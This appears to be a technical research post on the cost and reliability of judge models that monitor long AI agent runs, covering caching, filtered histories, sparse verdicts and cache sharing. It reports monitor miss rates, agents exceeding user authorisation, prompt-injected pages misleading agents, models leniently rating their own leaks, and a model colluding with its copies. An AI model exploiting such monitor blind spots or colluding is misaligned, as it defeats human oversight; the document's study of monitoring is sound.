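In the 200-step example, the judge with the 13-step window costs 4.28 million units, because almost everything it reads is billed at the full input price. Re-reading the whole record from a cache costs 3.40 million. The windowed judge therefore costs about a quarter more, even though it reads a seventh as much text. It becomes cheaper only on longer runs, because its cost grows linearly.

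A developer can recover most of the lost saving by dropping several steps at once. Suppose the judge must always see at least 13 steps, and the program drops $d$ steps whenever the history reaches $13+d$. At Anthropic's usual rates of 1.25 for a cache write and 0.1 for a cache read, the history then costs

$$\frac{L}{d}\Big[1.25\,(12+d) + 0.05\,(d-1)(d+24)\Big]$$

units per step. The first term covers the writes, including the rebuild after each cut, and the second covers the reads.

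| Steps dropped at once | Steps the judge sees | Units per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cache) | 13 | 19,500 |
| 3 | 13 to 15 | 10,725 |
| 10 | 13 to 22 | 6,420 |
| 16 | 13 to 28 | 6,094 |
| 40 | 13 to 52 | 7,118 |

Dropping about 16 steps at a time gives the lowest total. Larger blocks need fewer rebuilds, but the judge then reads a longer history at each step. With blocks of 16, the total for the 200-step example, including the instructions, is about 1.2 million units, and the judge sees more of the run than it would with the sliding window.

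OpenAI's retention ratio setting controls this. At 0.8, the system drops messages until the conversation takes up 80% of the limit. This is close to cutting 16 steps to 13, which saves 45% compared with sliding the window at every step. The cheapest block size corresponds to a ratio of about 0.45.

The tool-clearing feature in Anthropic's *Context editing* removes old tool results once a conversation passes a set length, 100,000 tokens by default. It leaves the tool calls in place, with a note where each result was. Each clearing invalidates part of the cache, so a developer can set a minimum number of tokens to remove, and the system clears nothing if it can't remove that many.

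At Pydantic's default interval, the block size hardly matters. Only about three of the 13 steps in the window were also in the previous window, so the judge has little to reuse.

### User messages and tool calls only

A developer can also give the judge a record of the whole run that leaves out some kinds of text. Claude Code does this in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, decides whether an action may run without the user's approval. Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's prose and the tool results, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

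Anthropic chose this filter mainly for security and because the classifier did worse with a fuller transcript, but it also means the judge reads far less. In the shopping-site runs that *Agent-Omit* analysed, actions made up 2.7% of the tokens. At that share, the filter would keep about 40 tokens of each step in the 200-step example. A judge that read the filtered history at every step would read 1.2 million tokens instead of 30.55 million. A coding agent's tool calls contain the code it writes, so they probably make up a larger share of the record. If they made up 20%, the judge would read 6.4 million tokens.

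The filtered history still grows with every step. At 40 tokens per step, the judge reads 1.2 million tokens over a 200-step run and about 4 million over a 400-step run. But the filter works well with a cache, because it removes the same kinds of text from every step and never changes what the judge has already read.

Filters that remove text later don't have this advantage. *AgentDiet* prunes redundant or expired content from an agent's record, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends it as a way to make regular audits affordable for smaller teams. Expired text was usually in earlier prompts, so pruning it during the run breaks the cache match. As with a window, removing a lot at once is cheaper than removing a little at a time.

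Without tool results, the judge often can't determine where a value came from. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that acts on "job abc123", which the user never mentioned. The classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a query from one it made up. The same would be true of order #W2378156 if the agent had looked it up. Anthropic accepts this loss, which matters less for a judge that checks whether the user authorised an action, since most of the evidence is in the user's messages, than for one that looks for invented facts.

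By contrast, the model that reviews Codex's actions gets a compact transcript, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The transcript includes relevant tool results and the agent's visible updates but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing information, though it rarely does.

Anthropic has since changed its classifier's input. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code now also leaves out tool calls that only read or search files, and adds the project's standing instructions. It checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes what it finds to the classifier. Developers can attach a note for the classifier to a tool's result. A short fact that a program has checked takes far fewer tokens than a tool's full output.

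This extra context seems to have helped. In tests described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on the test attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

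The filter can keep only what is still in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier finds that limit by re-reading the message at every check. When Claude Code shortens a long conversation, it may remove the message, and the classifier can then no longer see the limit. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

### A quick filter before a careful judge

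Claude Code allows many actions without running its classifier on them. These include calls to tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, and edits to files inside the project, which the developer can review later through version control. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model writes a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. The check ends there unless the model flags the action, in which case it gets the same prompt with a new final instruction to reason before deciding. Since only the end of the prompt changes, the second stage reads nearly all of it from the cache.

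If the filter flagged 8.5% of the steps in the 200-step example, a judge that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per flagged step would write about 34,000 tokens for about 17 steps, instead of 400,000 for all 200. With Claude Opus 5 and the full history, this would save about $9.15 in output tokens and add $1.30 in cache reads. The extra reads would cost less with a filtered history.

Anthropic measured the error rates of the filter alone and of both stages together. An agent's action is "overeager" if it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting a project's remote branches after a vague request to clean up.

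| Error | Actions tested | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless action | 10,000 real | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missing an overeager action | 52 real | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missing an attempt to leak data | 1,000 synthetic | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Misses increase because the second stage can release an action that the filter flagged but can't block one that the filter let through. It released about 95% of the flagged harmless actions and about 11% of the flagged overeager ones. The overeager sample is very small, so the 17% miss rate represents only about nine missed actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

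In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. The prompt included the user's own words, so the missing history doesn't seem to explain most of these errors.

The filter alone would interrupt long runs too often. In 200 checks of harmless actions, it would block about 17, while the two stages together would block about one. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session, a limit the filter alone would reach after about 235 harmless actions.

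In a later test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer, which is encouraging for a judge that reads a filtered history. But clearly dangerous commands are probably easier to catch than overeager ones, so the result doesn't show that the 17% miss rate has improved.

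The default classifier model is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers review actions as part of the agent's own requests, so the user doesn't pay for separate classifier calls.

The careful stage can also be a person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and a person reviewed the rest. A cheaper judge isn't always less accurate. Liu and colleagues compared a decision model with an ordinary model prompted for scores. The decision model cost about 43% less per score. Of the actions that had no effect, it failed to rank 57.1% at the bottom, compared with 80.8% for the ordinary model.

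### Long gaps between verdicts and the cache

If the cache expires between verdicts, judging fewer steps saves proportionally less than the reduction in verdicts. A judge that reviewed 7.2% of steps, the share in OpenAI's snapshot, would give about 14 verdicts over the 200-step example and would read about 2.2 million tokens if it saw the full history each time.

At 30 seconds per step, those verdicts would be about seven minutes apart, longer than Anthropic's default cache lifetime of five minutes. Judging would then cost 2.2 million units at the full input price, only about a third less than the 3.40 million for judging every step from a cache. With the one-hour cache, the cost would fall to about 0.8 million units.

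A judge that read only tool calls, at 40 tokens per step, would read about 87,000 tokens to give the same 14 verdicts. That is less than a third of the tokens in one full reading of the record, and caching would make little difference. The figure is rough because the two shares come from different agents, but it shows how much the savings grow when a developer combines a filter with fewer verdicts.

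OpenAI recommends reducing the number of reviews by adjusting the sandbox. If the reviewer keeps approving the same harmless command, the developer can add a narrow rule that allows it. A broad rule, such as one that allows every command starting with "python", would remove many of the checks the reviewer is meant to make.

### Errors between two verdicts

If the judge runs every ten steps, an error goes unevaluated for an average of 4.5 steps, and the agent may take more steps before it receives the correction. An agent that misreads a file at step 11 could build on the mistake until after step 20. This delay is acceptable only when the agent can undo its work.

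Some errors may never get a verdict. Pydantic's program runs only one evaluation at a time for each judge and skips the next one if the last is still running. If the evaluation from step 10 is still running at step 20, the next one happens at step 30. The 13-step window then starts at step 18, so the judge never sees steps 11 to 17. The program also cancels any evaluation still running when the agent finishes. At the default setting, a run with fewer than ten requests gets no evaluation.

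Sending only risky actions to a judge avoids delaying the others but leaves them unchecked. In auto mode, an agent can introduce a bug into a project file without the judge reviewing the edit. The developer may find the bug later in version control, but by then the agent may have spent many steps working around it.

To find the cause of a failure, a developer can start with sparse verdicts and add more where needed. If a judge that runs every ten steps reports a problem at step 120 but not at step 110, the developer can request separate verdicts on steps 111 to 120. This works only if the judge notices the problem soon after it begins.

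### Steps without a reward

Sparse judging is harder to use in training, where each action may need its own reward. Under MONA, the overseer's approval is the only part of the reward that reflects an action's value for later steps. If the judge skips a step that prepares for later work, the agent gets only the immediate reward, which may be zero, and has no incentive to learn that step.

A developer could treat ten steps as one and ask for a single approval. The overseer would then have to understand all ten actions together, and the agent could learn a plan within the block that the overseer wouldn't have approved step by step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough to evaluate accurately, which counts against grouping them this way.

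*SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a single score for a coding agent's whole run. After the run $\tau$ ends, a judge checks it against a rubric, a list of $K$ criteria for the task, and computes

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, q_k(\tau, c_k),$$

where $q_k$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the run meets criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. The judge needs to read the record only once if it scores all the criteria together.

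A whole-run score can separate runs with the same outcome. If two runs both fail to fix a bug, the one that got closer to the faulty code can score higher. *SWE-TRACE* uses whole-run scores partly because its training data compares complete runs and has no human labels for individual steps.

But the score doesn't show which steps made the run better. If an agent finds the bug at step 30 and then spends 100 steps on pointless edits, every step gets the same score. The useful steps can be told from the pointless ones only by comparing many runs during training. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, agents did better when each step could get its own credit. Sparse judging reduces the reading but loses that information.

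## Can the judge reuse the agent's own cache?

By the time a judge reads a step, the agent's model has already processed nearly all of the same text. A judge that could use the agent's key-value cache would not have to process the history even once.

The judge normally can't reuse the agent's cache, because it usually has its own instructions and is often a different model. A model computes each token's key and value with its own weights, so a different model gets different keys and values from the same text. They also depend on every earlier token, so even the same model gets different ones if its prompt opens with different instructions or a different list of tools.

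A developer can reuse the agent's cache by asking the agent's own model for the verdict, by training an adapter that leaves the existing cache valid, or by correcting the cache to roughly fit the judge. Asking the agent's model is easiest, but there is evidence that models are more lenient towards actions in their own context. Correcting the cache changes the computation and can change the verdict.

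### What sharing would save

On a developer's own machines, a judge that shares the agent's cache doesn't have to process the history separately or store a second copy of the cache. With a separate cache, the judge processes 302,000 tokens over the 200-step example, about as much as the agent reads, and the second copy grows to about 9 gigabytes by Alderson's estimate.

A provider's customer saves much less, because they still pay for the judge to read the history from the cache at every step and avoid only the cost of writing it to the cache a second time. At Anthropic's usual rates, judging the example costs about 3.06 million units instead of 3.40 million, a saving of 10%.

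The judge's instructions can cancel that saving. The agent's prompt comes first, so the judge's instructions have to follow the history, and the customer pays the full input price for them at every step. If they are longer than about 1,700 tokens, sharing costs more than a separate cache. This assumes the agent's instructions are as short as the judge's. A long list of tools would make sharing even more expensive.

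### A verdict from the agent's own model

To get a verdict this way, the program adds a message to the end of the agent's conversation, asking whether the latest action was right. It records the answer, then continues the run without that exchange. The model and the earlier text stay the same, so ordinary prefix reuse works. The developer has to leave the agent's tool list in place even if the judge shouldn't call any tools, because removing it would change the start of the prompt.

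This kind of reuse is exact apart from rounding. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a program that scored several continuations of a shared opening from one cache, which cut the number of token positions it processed by 87%. To check the scores, the program rescored a random sample without the cache and required the log-probabilities to agree to within 0.001, or about 0.1% of the probability. A difference that small could change a verdict only if the judge were almost exactly undecided.

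But to reuse the cache, the judge has to read the agent's context unchanged. It reads the agent's instructions first, then all the reasoning that led the agent to its action. If a web page contained hidden instructions that misled the agent, the judge reads those too. Claude Code removes tool results for its classifier, but doing that here would lose the cache match.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions for correctness or risk to test whether models judge an action differently when it appears to be their own. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In another condition, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. This second layout is the one that lets a judge share the agent's cache.

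When GPT-5 rated its own patches for software bugs in a new conversation, its AUROC, the chance that it rated a random working patch above a random broken one, was 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. It rated patches more leniently in these two cases, and ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

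Some of the changes were dangerous. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it appeared to have leaked them itself. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently help.

These tests used single actions and models from 2025 or earlier, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a 200-step run. The effect could be worse in a long run, since the context would contain many more of the model's own decisions. Khullar and colleagues warn that saving money by sharing the agent's cache probably makes a monitor less accurate. A developer could also miss the problem by testing the judge only on actions from other models, where the effect is often much weaker.

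### Adapters that leave the history alone

An adapter is a small set of trained numbers added to a model's weights to specialise it for a task, such as judging. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ has few independent parameters. This changes the keys and values of every token, so the model has to reprocess the whole history when the program switches the adapter on.

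Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by applying the adapter only from a short activation phrase onwards. If $W$ is the matrix that produces the keys, the key of token $t$ is then

$$k_t = \begin{cases} x_t W & \text{if } t < a, \\ x_t (W+\Delta) & \text{if } t \ge a, \end{cases}$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input for that token and the phrase starts at token $a$. Queries and values follow the same rule. Since attention never looks forward, everything the model computes before the phrase is identical to what it computes without the adapter. The agent's cache therefore fits exactly, and the judge processes only the phrase and its own verdict.

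In tests on seven models of up to 14 billion parameters, an evaluator that wrote 16 tokens ran up to 35 times faster with activated LoRA than with ordinary LoRA. The advantage grew with the length of the prompt. Across seven training tasks and four models, average accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower with activated LoRA, a difference well within chance, but individual results varied a lot. On a task with Hindi sentences, one model scored 86% with ordinary LoRA and 35% with activated LoRA. An activated LoRA adapter caught 86.3% of attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, compared with 89.8% for ordinary LoRA.

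An ordinary adapter can change how the model reads the history and so mark information that the verdict will need. An activated adapter has to use the history as the agent's model read it, which could plausibly explain some loss. Greenewald and colleagues found that an activated adapter sometimes needs more parameters to match an ordinary one.

The serving software also has to support this reuse. vLLM normally includes an adapter's identifier in the codes it uses to find matching blocks, so the agent's blocks never match the judge's. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, removed the identifier for text before the activation phrase. This made an adapter's response up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA. Several adapters can use the same cache, so a developer could train one for each of the four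 kinds of error in Pisupati and colleagues' prompt and run them all without reprocessing the history for each.

A judge that only gives a score can be even smaller. In *KV-PRM*, Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) add a single question-mark token after the agent's text and switch on an adapter to process it. The score is the probability the model gives to a plus sign rather than a minus sign. On maths problems, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, this scorer did about as well as, and often better than, one that was trained on the same data but read the text itself.

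Kuang and colleagues report up to 5,000 times less computation per score, but they compare their method with a scorer that rereads the whole text each time. A scorer with its own cache would process only the new step. In the 200-step example, that is still 1,500 tokens per verdict, compared with one for KV-PRM.

They also argue that a cache contains more information than the text. But a model computes the cache entirely from the text and its weights, so the cache can't contain evidence about the run that is missing from the text, such as whether order #W2378156 really exists. It can make the model's interpretation of the text easier to use, which may explain why one extra token is enough.

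The same idea works while the agent is still writing. In *Run One, Get Two* (2026), a safety verifier reads the keys and values stored by the model it is checking and discards its own after each token, so it needs no second cache that grows with the text. *PrefillShare* (2026) fine-tunes models with different specialities to read one shared cache, so a judge could differ from the agent by more than a small adapter.

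All of these methods require access to the agent's weights, control over the serving software, and labelled steps for training. A developer whose agent runs on a closed model can use them only if the provider offers them.

### Correcting a cache that doesn't fit

Approximate reuse means adjusting a cache that is wrong for the judge to try to make it close enough to use. The cache can be wrong because the judge and the agent have different weights, different earlier text, or both.

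*DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied models with the same architecture but different fine-tuning. When one model used another's entire cache, accuracy on questions that combine facts from several documents often fell by more than half. About 11% of layers, on average, caused most of the damage, and these layers stayed much the same from one input to another. DroidSpeak recomputes a continuous group of layers that includes the sensitive ones and reuses the cache for the rest. This made prefill 1.7 to 3.1 times faster with little loss of quality.

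That is a modest gain for a step judge. DroidSpeak also has to store the internal results from which the recomputation starts, and these can take two to four times as much space as the cache. A judge with its own cache already avoids reprocessing old steps, so partial recomputation would speed up only the first reading of each new step.

*KVCOMM* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reuses cached keys and values when the earlier text differs. It keeps the model's weights the same and estimates how the new opening shifts the keys and values. It first adjusts the keys for their new positions. It then looks for similar passages whose shifts it has already measured, called anchors, and applies a weighted average of those shifts. If no anchor is close enough, it processes the text normally. The method reused over 70% of the text in several multi-agent tasks. On a set of school maths problems, it lowered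 accuracy by less than 2.5%.

*KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026), an independent comparison of 11 correction and compression methods on questions about documents, found a less favourable trade-off. It measured how much of the benefit of having the documents remained under each method, compared with processing the full text. On questions that needed several documents, KVCOMM kept nearly all of the benefit, but it cut the time to the first word by only 18% across the benchmark because it had to process unfamiliar documents normally. The best of the much faster methods kept about half of the benefit. A step judge's history is new in every run, so KVCOMM would probably have to process much of it normally too.

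The losses also depended on the model. Adjusting positions alone kept 41% of the benefit on one model with 8 billion parameters and 3% on another. A developer would therefore have to retest the method after changing the judge's model.

Reuse between less closely related models is harder because their caches can have different shapes. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) describes an NVIDIA method that uses linear formulas to predict one model's cache from that of another model in the same family. This could let a larger judge start from a smaller agent's cache, but the prediction is approximate.

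### When the judge changes its choice

Question-answering tests of cache reuse can miss its effects on a judge. In *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four agents answer each question. A judge then compared the answers, named the best one and wrote a final answer. The agents and the judge all used the same small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). Each agent saw the previous agents' answers in some runs and worked independently in others. Liang and colleagues kept the four texts fixed and changed only how the judge got its cache, so any change in the judge's choice came from the reuse method. They also tried shuffling the answers.

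The table compares normal processing, or full prefill, with KVCOMM. "Same choice" is how often the judge picked the same answer as it did with full prefill. Choosing at random would give about 25%. The accuracy figures are for the original order.

| Task | How agents worked | Accuracy, full prefill | Accuracy, KVCOMM | Same choice | Same choice, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | In turn | 45.1% | 39.2% | 66.7% | 39.9% |
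| MMLU | Independently | 49.0% | 47.1% | 58.2% | 46.4% |
| GSM8K | In turn | 71.3% | 64.1% | 87.9% | 51.8% |
| GSM8K | Independently | 67.3% | 39.6% | 59.2% | 34.4% |
| HumanEval | In turn | 33.5% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 21.7% |
| HumanEval | Independently | 28.6% | 31.7% | 61.5% | 32.9% |

On MMLU with independent agents, the judge changed its choice on 42% of questions, but accuracy fell by only two points, so someone who monitored only the final answers would hardly have noticed. This happened even though KVCOMM reused fewer than half of the answer blocks and processed the others normally.

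However, accuracy fell in some cases, including by 28 points on GSM8K with independent agents. Adjusting only the positions was worse, lowering GSM8K accuracy from 71.3% to 11.8% when the agents worked in turn. On HumanEval, reuse raised accuracy, so the choices made with full prefill weren't necessarily the best ones. Some changes in the judge's choice were also harmless, as in one example where it switched between two correct answers with almost the same reasoning.

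Liang and colleagues attribute the changes to lost interaction between the answers. With full prefill, the model reads the second answer with the first in its context, so the second answer's keys and values can reflect how the two compare. A cache made elsewhere lacks that comparison. The judge also paid less attention to the later answers when it used such a cache.

To test this explanation, they processed the full prompt normally but blocked each answer from attending to the earlier ones. On MMLU in the original order, accuracy fell by about one point, but the judge made the same choice only 22% to 29% of the time. This is good evidence that the interaction between answers affects which one the judge picks. The evidence for some other explanations was weaker. Sharing anchors among the agents helped only slightly in the original order, and storing more of them didn't restore the judge's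 choices after shuffling. Models of up to 14 billion parameters were more accurate but not reliably more consistent.

### From four answers to one step

A step judge that uses the agent's cache should lose less of this interaction. The agent's model processed the steps in order, so the cache for step 150 already reflects steps 1 to 149. The cache doesn't have the judge's instructions at the start, but if the judge runs on the agent's model, they can be added at the end without any approximation.

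The problem returns if the developer edits the history. Suppose a program deletes a misleading web page from step 20 but keeps the cache for later steps. The model computed those later keys and values with the page in its context, so they can still carry the page's influence. Filtering the cache this way doesn't give the same protection as filtering the text.

Reusing the cache is also a concern if the judge's weights differ from the agent's. To check order #W2378156, a judge has to connect the agent's request with a message from much earlier in the run. This resembles the questions that combine several documents, on which approximate reuse did worst. But a step judge gives a verdict on one action rather than choosing between four similar answers, so small errors in the cache may change fewer verdicts.

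To measure this, a developer could judge the same recorded steps with full prefill and with a corrected cache, then compare both sets of verdicts with human labels. The labels matter because the full-prefill verdicts can be wrong too. It would also help to reword the judge's instructions slightly and count how many verdicts change from that alone.

### Shared weights or shared context

With exact reuse, the judge may not be independent enough. The results for GPT-5's patches help separate two possible causes of leniency, shared weights and the layout of the conversation. GPT-5 did well on its own patches in a new conversation, so sharing the agent's weights wasn't enough to cause leniency. Claude Sonnet 4 also reached 0.99 on GPT-5's patches when they appeared in its own previous turn, so the layout wasn't enough either. Accuracy fell when the model and the context were both the agent's,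 and exact reuse without an adapter requires both.

A new conversation with the same model therefore removes much of the known problem at little cost. In the 200-step example, a separate cache adds at most about $1.74 on Claude Opus 5. Someone who runs a large agent on their own machines would have to process every run in full a second time, which gives them more reason to try an adapter. Training on labelled steps might make an adapter less lenient, but a developer would have to check this on the agent's own actions.

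Using the same model in a new conversation still has risks. Khullar and colleagues review earlier studies which found that models tend to prefer their own outputs and those of related models. Models also failed to correct mistakes in their own text that they corrected in text from others. If an agent calls a function that doesn't exist because its model treats that function as real, a judge with the same weights may make the same mistake. A model that was deliberately working against its developers might also approve the actions of its copies, although the leniency in these tests can be explained without such intent.

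A fuller experiment would have two models of similar ability each complete a set of long runs. Experts would label the steps, and both models would judge every run twice, once in a new conversation and once at the end of the original context. The effect of shared weights would be the extra errors each model misses in its own runs when judging in a new conversation, after adjusting for each judge's ability and the difficulty of each set of runs. Comparing each judge's results across the two contexts would give the effect of shared context.

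The judges should process every prompt in full, so that errors in a corrected cache can't affect the comparison. Another condition could keep the agent's instructions but quote its steps in a user's message, to test whether the judge is lenient because of the instructions or because it appears to have written the steps itself. Missed errors and false alarms need separate counts, since a judge that approves more steps overall will miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms.

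## Which method costs least over a long run?

Summaries save money on long runs even when the judge can read the history from a cache, which on most Claude models costs a tenth of the ordinary input price per token. The amount saved depends on how often the judge rewrites the summary. Judging the 200-step example costs as much as 3.50 million ordinary input tokens if the judge re-reads everything from a cache, 1.64 million if it rewrites a summary at every step, and 0.79 million if it rewrites one every ten steps.

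### The cost of the 200-step example

These totals assume that a cache write costs 1.25 units per token, a cache read 0.1 and output 5. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives these ratios for most Claude models, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives them for GPT-6 Astra. The judge writes the 1,000-token summary in the same call as the verdict.

| Method | Million units | On Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no cache | 30.65 | $153.25 |
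| Full history from a cache | 3.50 | $17.51 |
| Summary rewritten at every step | 1.64 | $8.21 |
| Window of five steps | 1.63 | $8.14 |
| Full history from a cache, judged every fifth step | 0.99 | $4.95 |
| Summary rewritten every ten steps, cached steps in between | 0.79 | $3.97 |
| One reading after the run | 0.40 | $2.01 |

Every method that gives 200 verdicts pays 100,000 units to write them. A judge that rewrites its summary at every step reads the instructions from the cache and pays the full input price for the old summary and the new step. Each step costs

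$$0.1 \times 2{,}000 + 1{,}000 + 1{,}500 + 5 \times 1{,}100 = 8{,}200$$

units. A five-step window happens to cost the same, with 200 units for instructions, 7,500 for steps and 500 for the verdict. Its total is slightly lower because the first four windows are shorter. If the program dropped ten steps at a time, the window could use the cache too, and its total would fall to about 0.91 million.

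Judging every fifth step takes 40 calls. The judge still writes the whole record to the cache, which costs 377,500 units, but it reads only 5.93 million old tokens instead of 30.25 million.

If the judge rewrites its summary every ten steps, each block of ten steps costs 39,650 units: 20,000 for storing the summary and the steps, 9,650 for cache reads, 5,000 for the verdicts and 5,000 for the new summary.

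The single reading costs least, but it can't stop an action.

### When a summary becomes cheaper

Suppose that a cache read costs $r$ times the input price, a cache write $w$ times and output $p$ times. For a step of $L$ tokens and a summary of $S$ tokens, rewriting the summary is cheaper at step $k$ if

$$rL(k-1) + (w-1)L > (1+p)S.$$

The left side is the cost of reading the earlier steps from the cache, plus the extra charge for storing the new step. The right side is the cost of reading the old summary and writing the next one. The instructions and the verdict cost the same in both methods, so they cancel out.

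In the example, this becomes $150(k-1) + 375 > 6{,}000$, which is true from step 39. The summary costs more than the full history at each of the first 38 steps, and the later savings have to make up for that. Over a whole run, the average step has only half as much history before it as the last step, so the summary becomes cheaper in total after about 76 steps.

It takes this long because the summary is made of output tokens, the most expensive kind. Writing 1,000 of them costs as much as reading 50,000 tokens from the cache, which is about 33 steps of history. A changed summary also no longer matches the cache, so reading it costs 1,000 units instead of 100.

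Rewriting the summary less often reduces both costs. If the judge does it every $m$ steps, the cost per step is

$$2{,}675 + \frac{6{,}150}{m} + 75(m-1).$$

The second term is the cost of rewriting the summary, spread over $m$ steps. The third is the cost of reading the steps that have accumulated since the last rewrite. The total is lowest when the summary is rewritten every nine steps, but any interval from five to 20 steps costs at most about 11% more. From about step 15 onward, using a summary rewritten every ten steps costs less than re-reading the full history.

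exe.dev makes a similar argument about coding agents. Starting a new conversation means giving the agent the context again, but the company thinks this is very likely cheaper than continuing a long one.

### Break-even points on real price lists

The table shows when rewriting a summary at every step becomes cheaper in total than re-reading the full history from a cache. This break-even point depends on all three price ratios. DeepSeek and some older models listed in OpenAI's *Pricing* have no separate charge for cache writes.

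| Model | Write | Read | Output | Summary cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 14 steps |
| Most Claude models, GPT-6 Astra | 1.25 | 0.1 | 5 | 76 steps |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0.1 | 8 | 121 steps |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.25 | 0.05 | 5 | 151 steps |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1 | 0.033 | 3 | 161 steps |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 | 0.025 | 5 | 301 steps |

On GPT-4o, developers had good reason to summarise even short runs. On Claude Fable 5.2, rewriting a summary at every step would cost more than keeping the full history throughout the 200-step example. Google charges for cache storage by the hour, so the break-even point on its models also depends on how quickly the agent works.

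A summary can still cost less than the full history when cache reads are cheap. At Fable's price ratios, the full history costs 1.23 million units over 200 steps, and a summary rewritten every ten steps costs 0.65 million. With the other ratios unchanged, the full history would be cheaper only if a cache read cost less than about 0.4% of the input price. DeepSeek once charged about 0.8% on V4-Pro, when output cost twice the input price. At those ratios, the full history would have cost 0.59 million units and the ten-step summary 0.42 million.

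### Changing one assumption at a time

Each column below changes one assumption and keeps the others. All figures are in millions of units.

| Method | Steps of 3,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens of reasoning per verdict | No usable cache | Reads at 0.025 | Four candidates per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no cache | 60.80 | 32.65 | 30.65 | 30.65 | 122.60 |
| Full history from a cache | 6.86 | 5.50 | 30.65 | 1.23 | 14.05 |
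| Summary at every step | 1.94 | 3.64 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 3.43 |
| Window of five steps | 3.11 | 3.63 | 1.99 | 1.60 | 3.60 |
| Judged every fifth step | 1.95 | 1.39 | 6.25 | 0.55 | 3.13 |
| Summary every ten steps | 1.30 | 2.79 | 2.44 | 0.65 | 2.87 |
| One reading after the run | 0.70 | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | – |

Longer steps favour summaries, as long as the summary doesn't grow too. Doubling the step length nearly doubles the cost of the window and the full history, but adds only 18% to the cost of rewriting a summary at every step. This lowers the break-even point from 76 steps to 36. Shorter steps have the opposite effect. At 500 tokens per step, reading the full history from a cache costs 1.26 million units over 200 steps, compared with 1.44 million for the rewritten summary.

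When the judge writes out reasoning for each verdict, the total cost depends more on the number of verdicts than on the length of the history. Writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning costs 10,000 units, which is more than judging a step with a rewritten summary costs without reasoning. Judging every fifth step is therefore cheapest. A single request can't include this much reasoning for every step, because it would need 420,000 tokens of output. The limit for one response is 128,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

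If the cache expires before every call, a developer saves money by turning caching off, and rewriting the summary at every step becomes cheaper than rewriting it every ten steps.

Judging less often can cost more if the gaps between verdicts are long. At 90 seconds per step, Anthropic's five-minute cache expires between verdicts for a judge that runs every fifth step. That judge would cost 6.25 million units with caching off, compared with 3.50 million for judging all 200 steps. With the one-hour cache, it would cost 1.22 million.

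A prompt can also be too short to cache. Anthropic's minimum is 512 tokens on its newest models but 4,096 on Claude Opus 4.6. The example's 2,000 tokens of instructions are too short to cache separately on Opus 4.6, so rewriting a summary at every step would cost 2.00 million units on that model.

The figures for four candidates overstate the cost because they assume that each candidate is as long as a full step, although a candidate has no result yet. The judge reads the history for every candidate but updates its summary only once. The update needs a separate call because it must include the chosen candidate, and the agent chooses only after the judge has scored them all. Even with this call, a summary rewritten at every step becomes cheaper in total after about 23 steps.

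### Surcharges and discounts

Some providers charge more for long prompts, which raises the cost of methods that send the whole record. For GPT-6 Astra, too, OpenAI doubles the input price for prompts of over 272,000 tokens and charges 50% more for output. The single reading has 302,000 tokens, so its cost rises from 0.40 million units to 0.75 million. That is almost as much as the cost of rewriting a summary every ten steps, a method whose prompts are never long enough for the surcharge.

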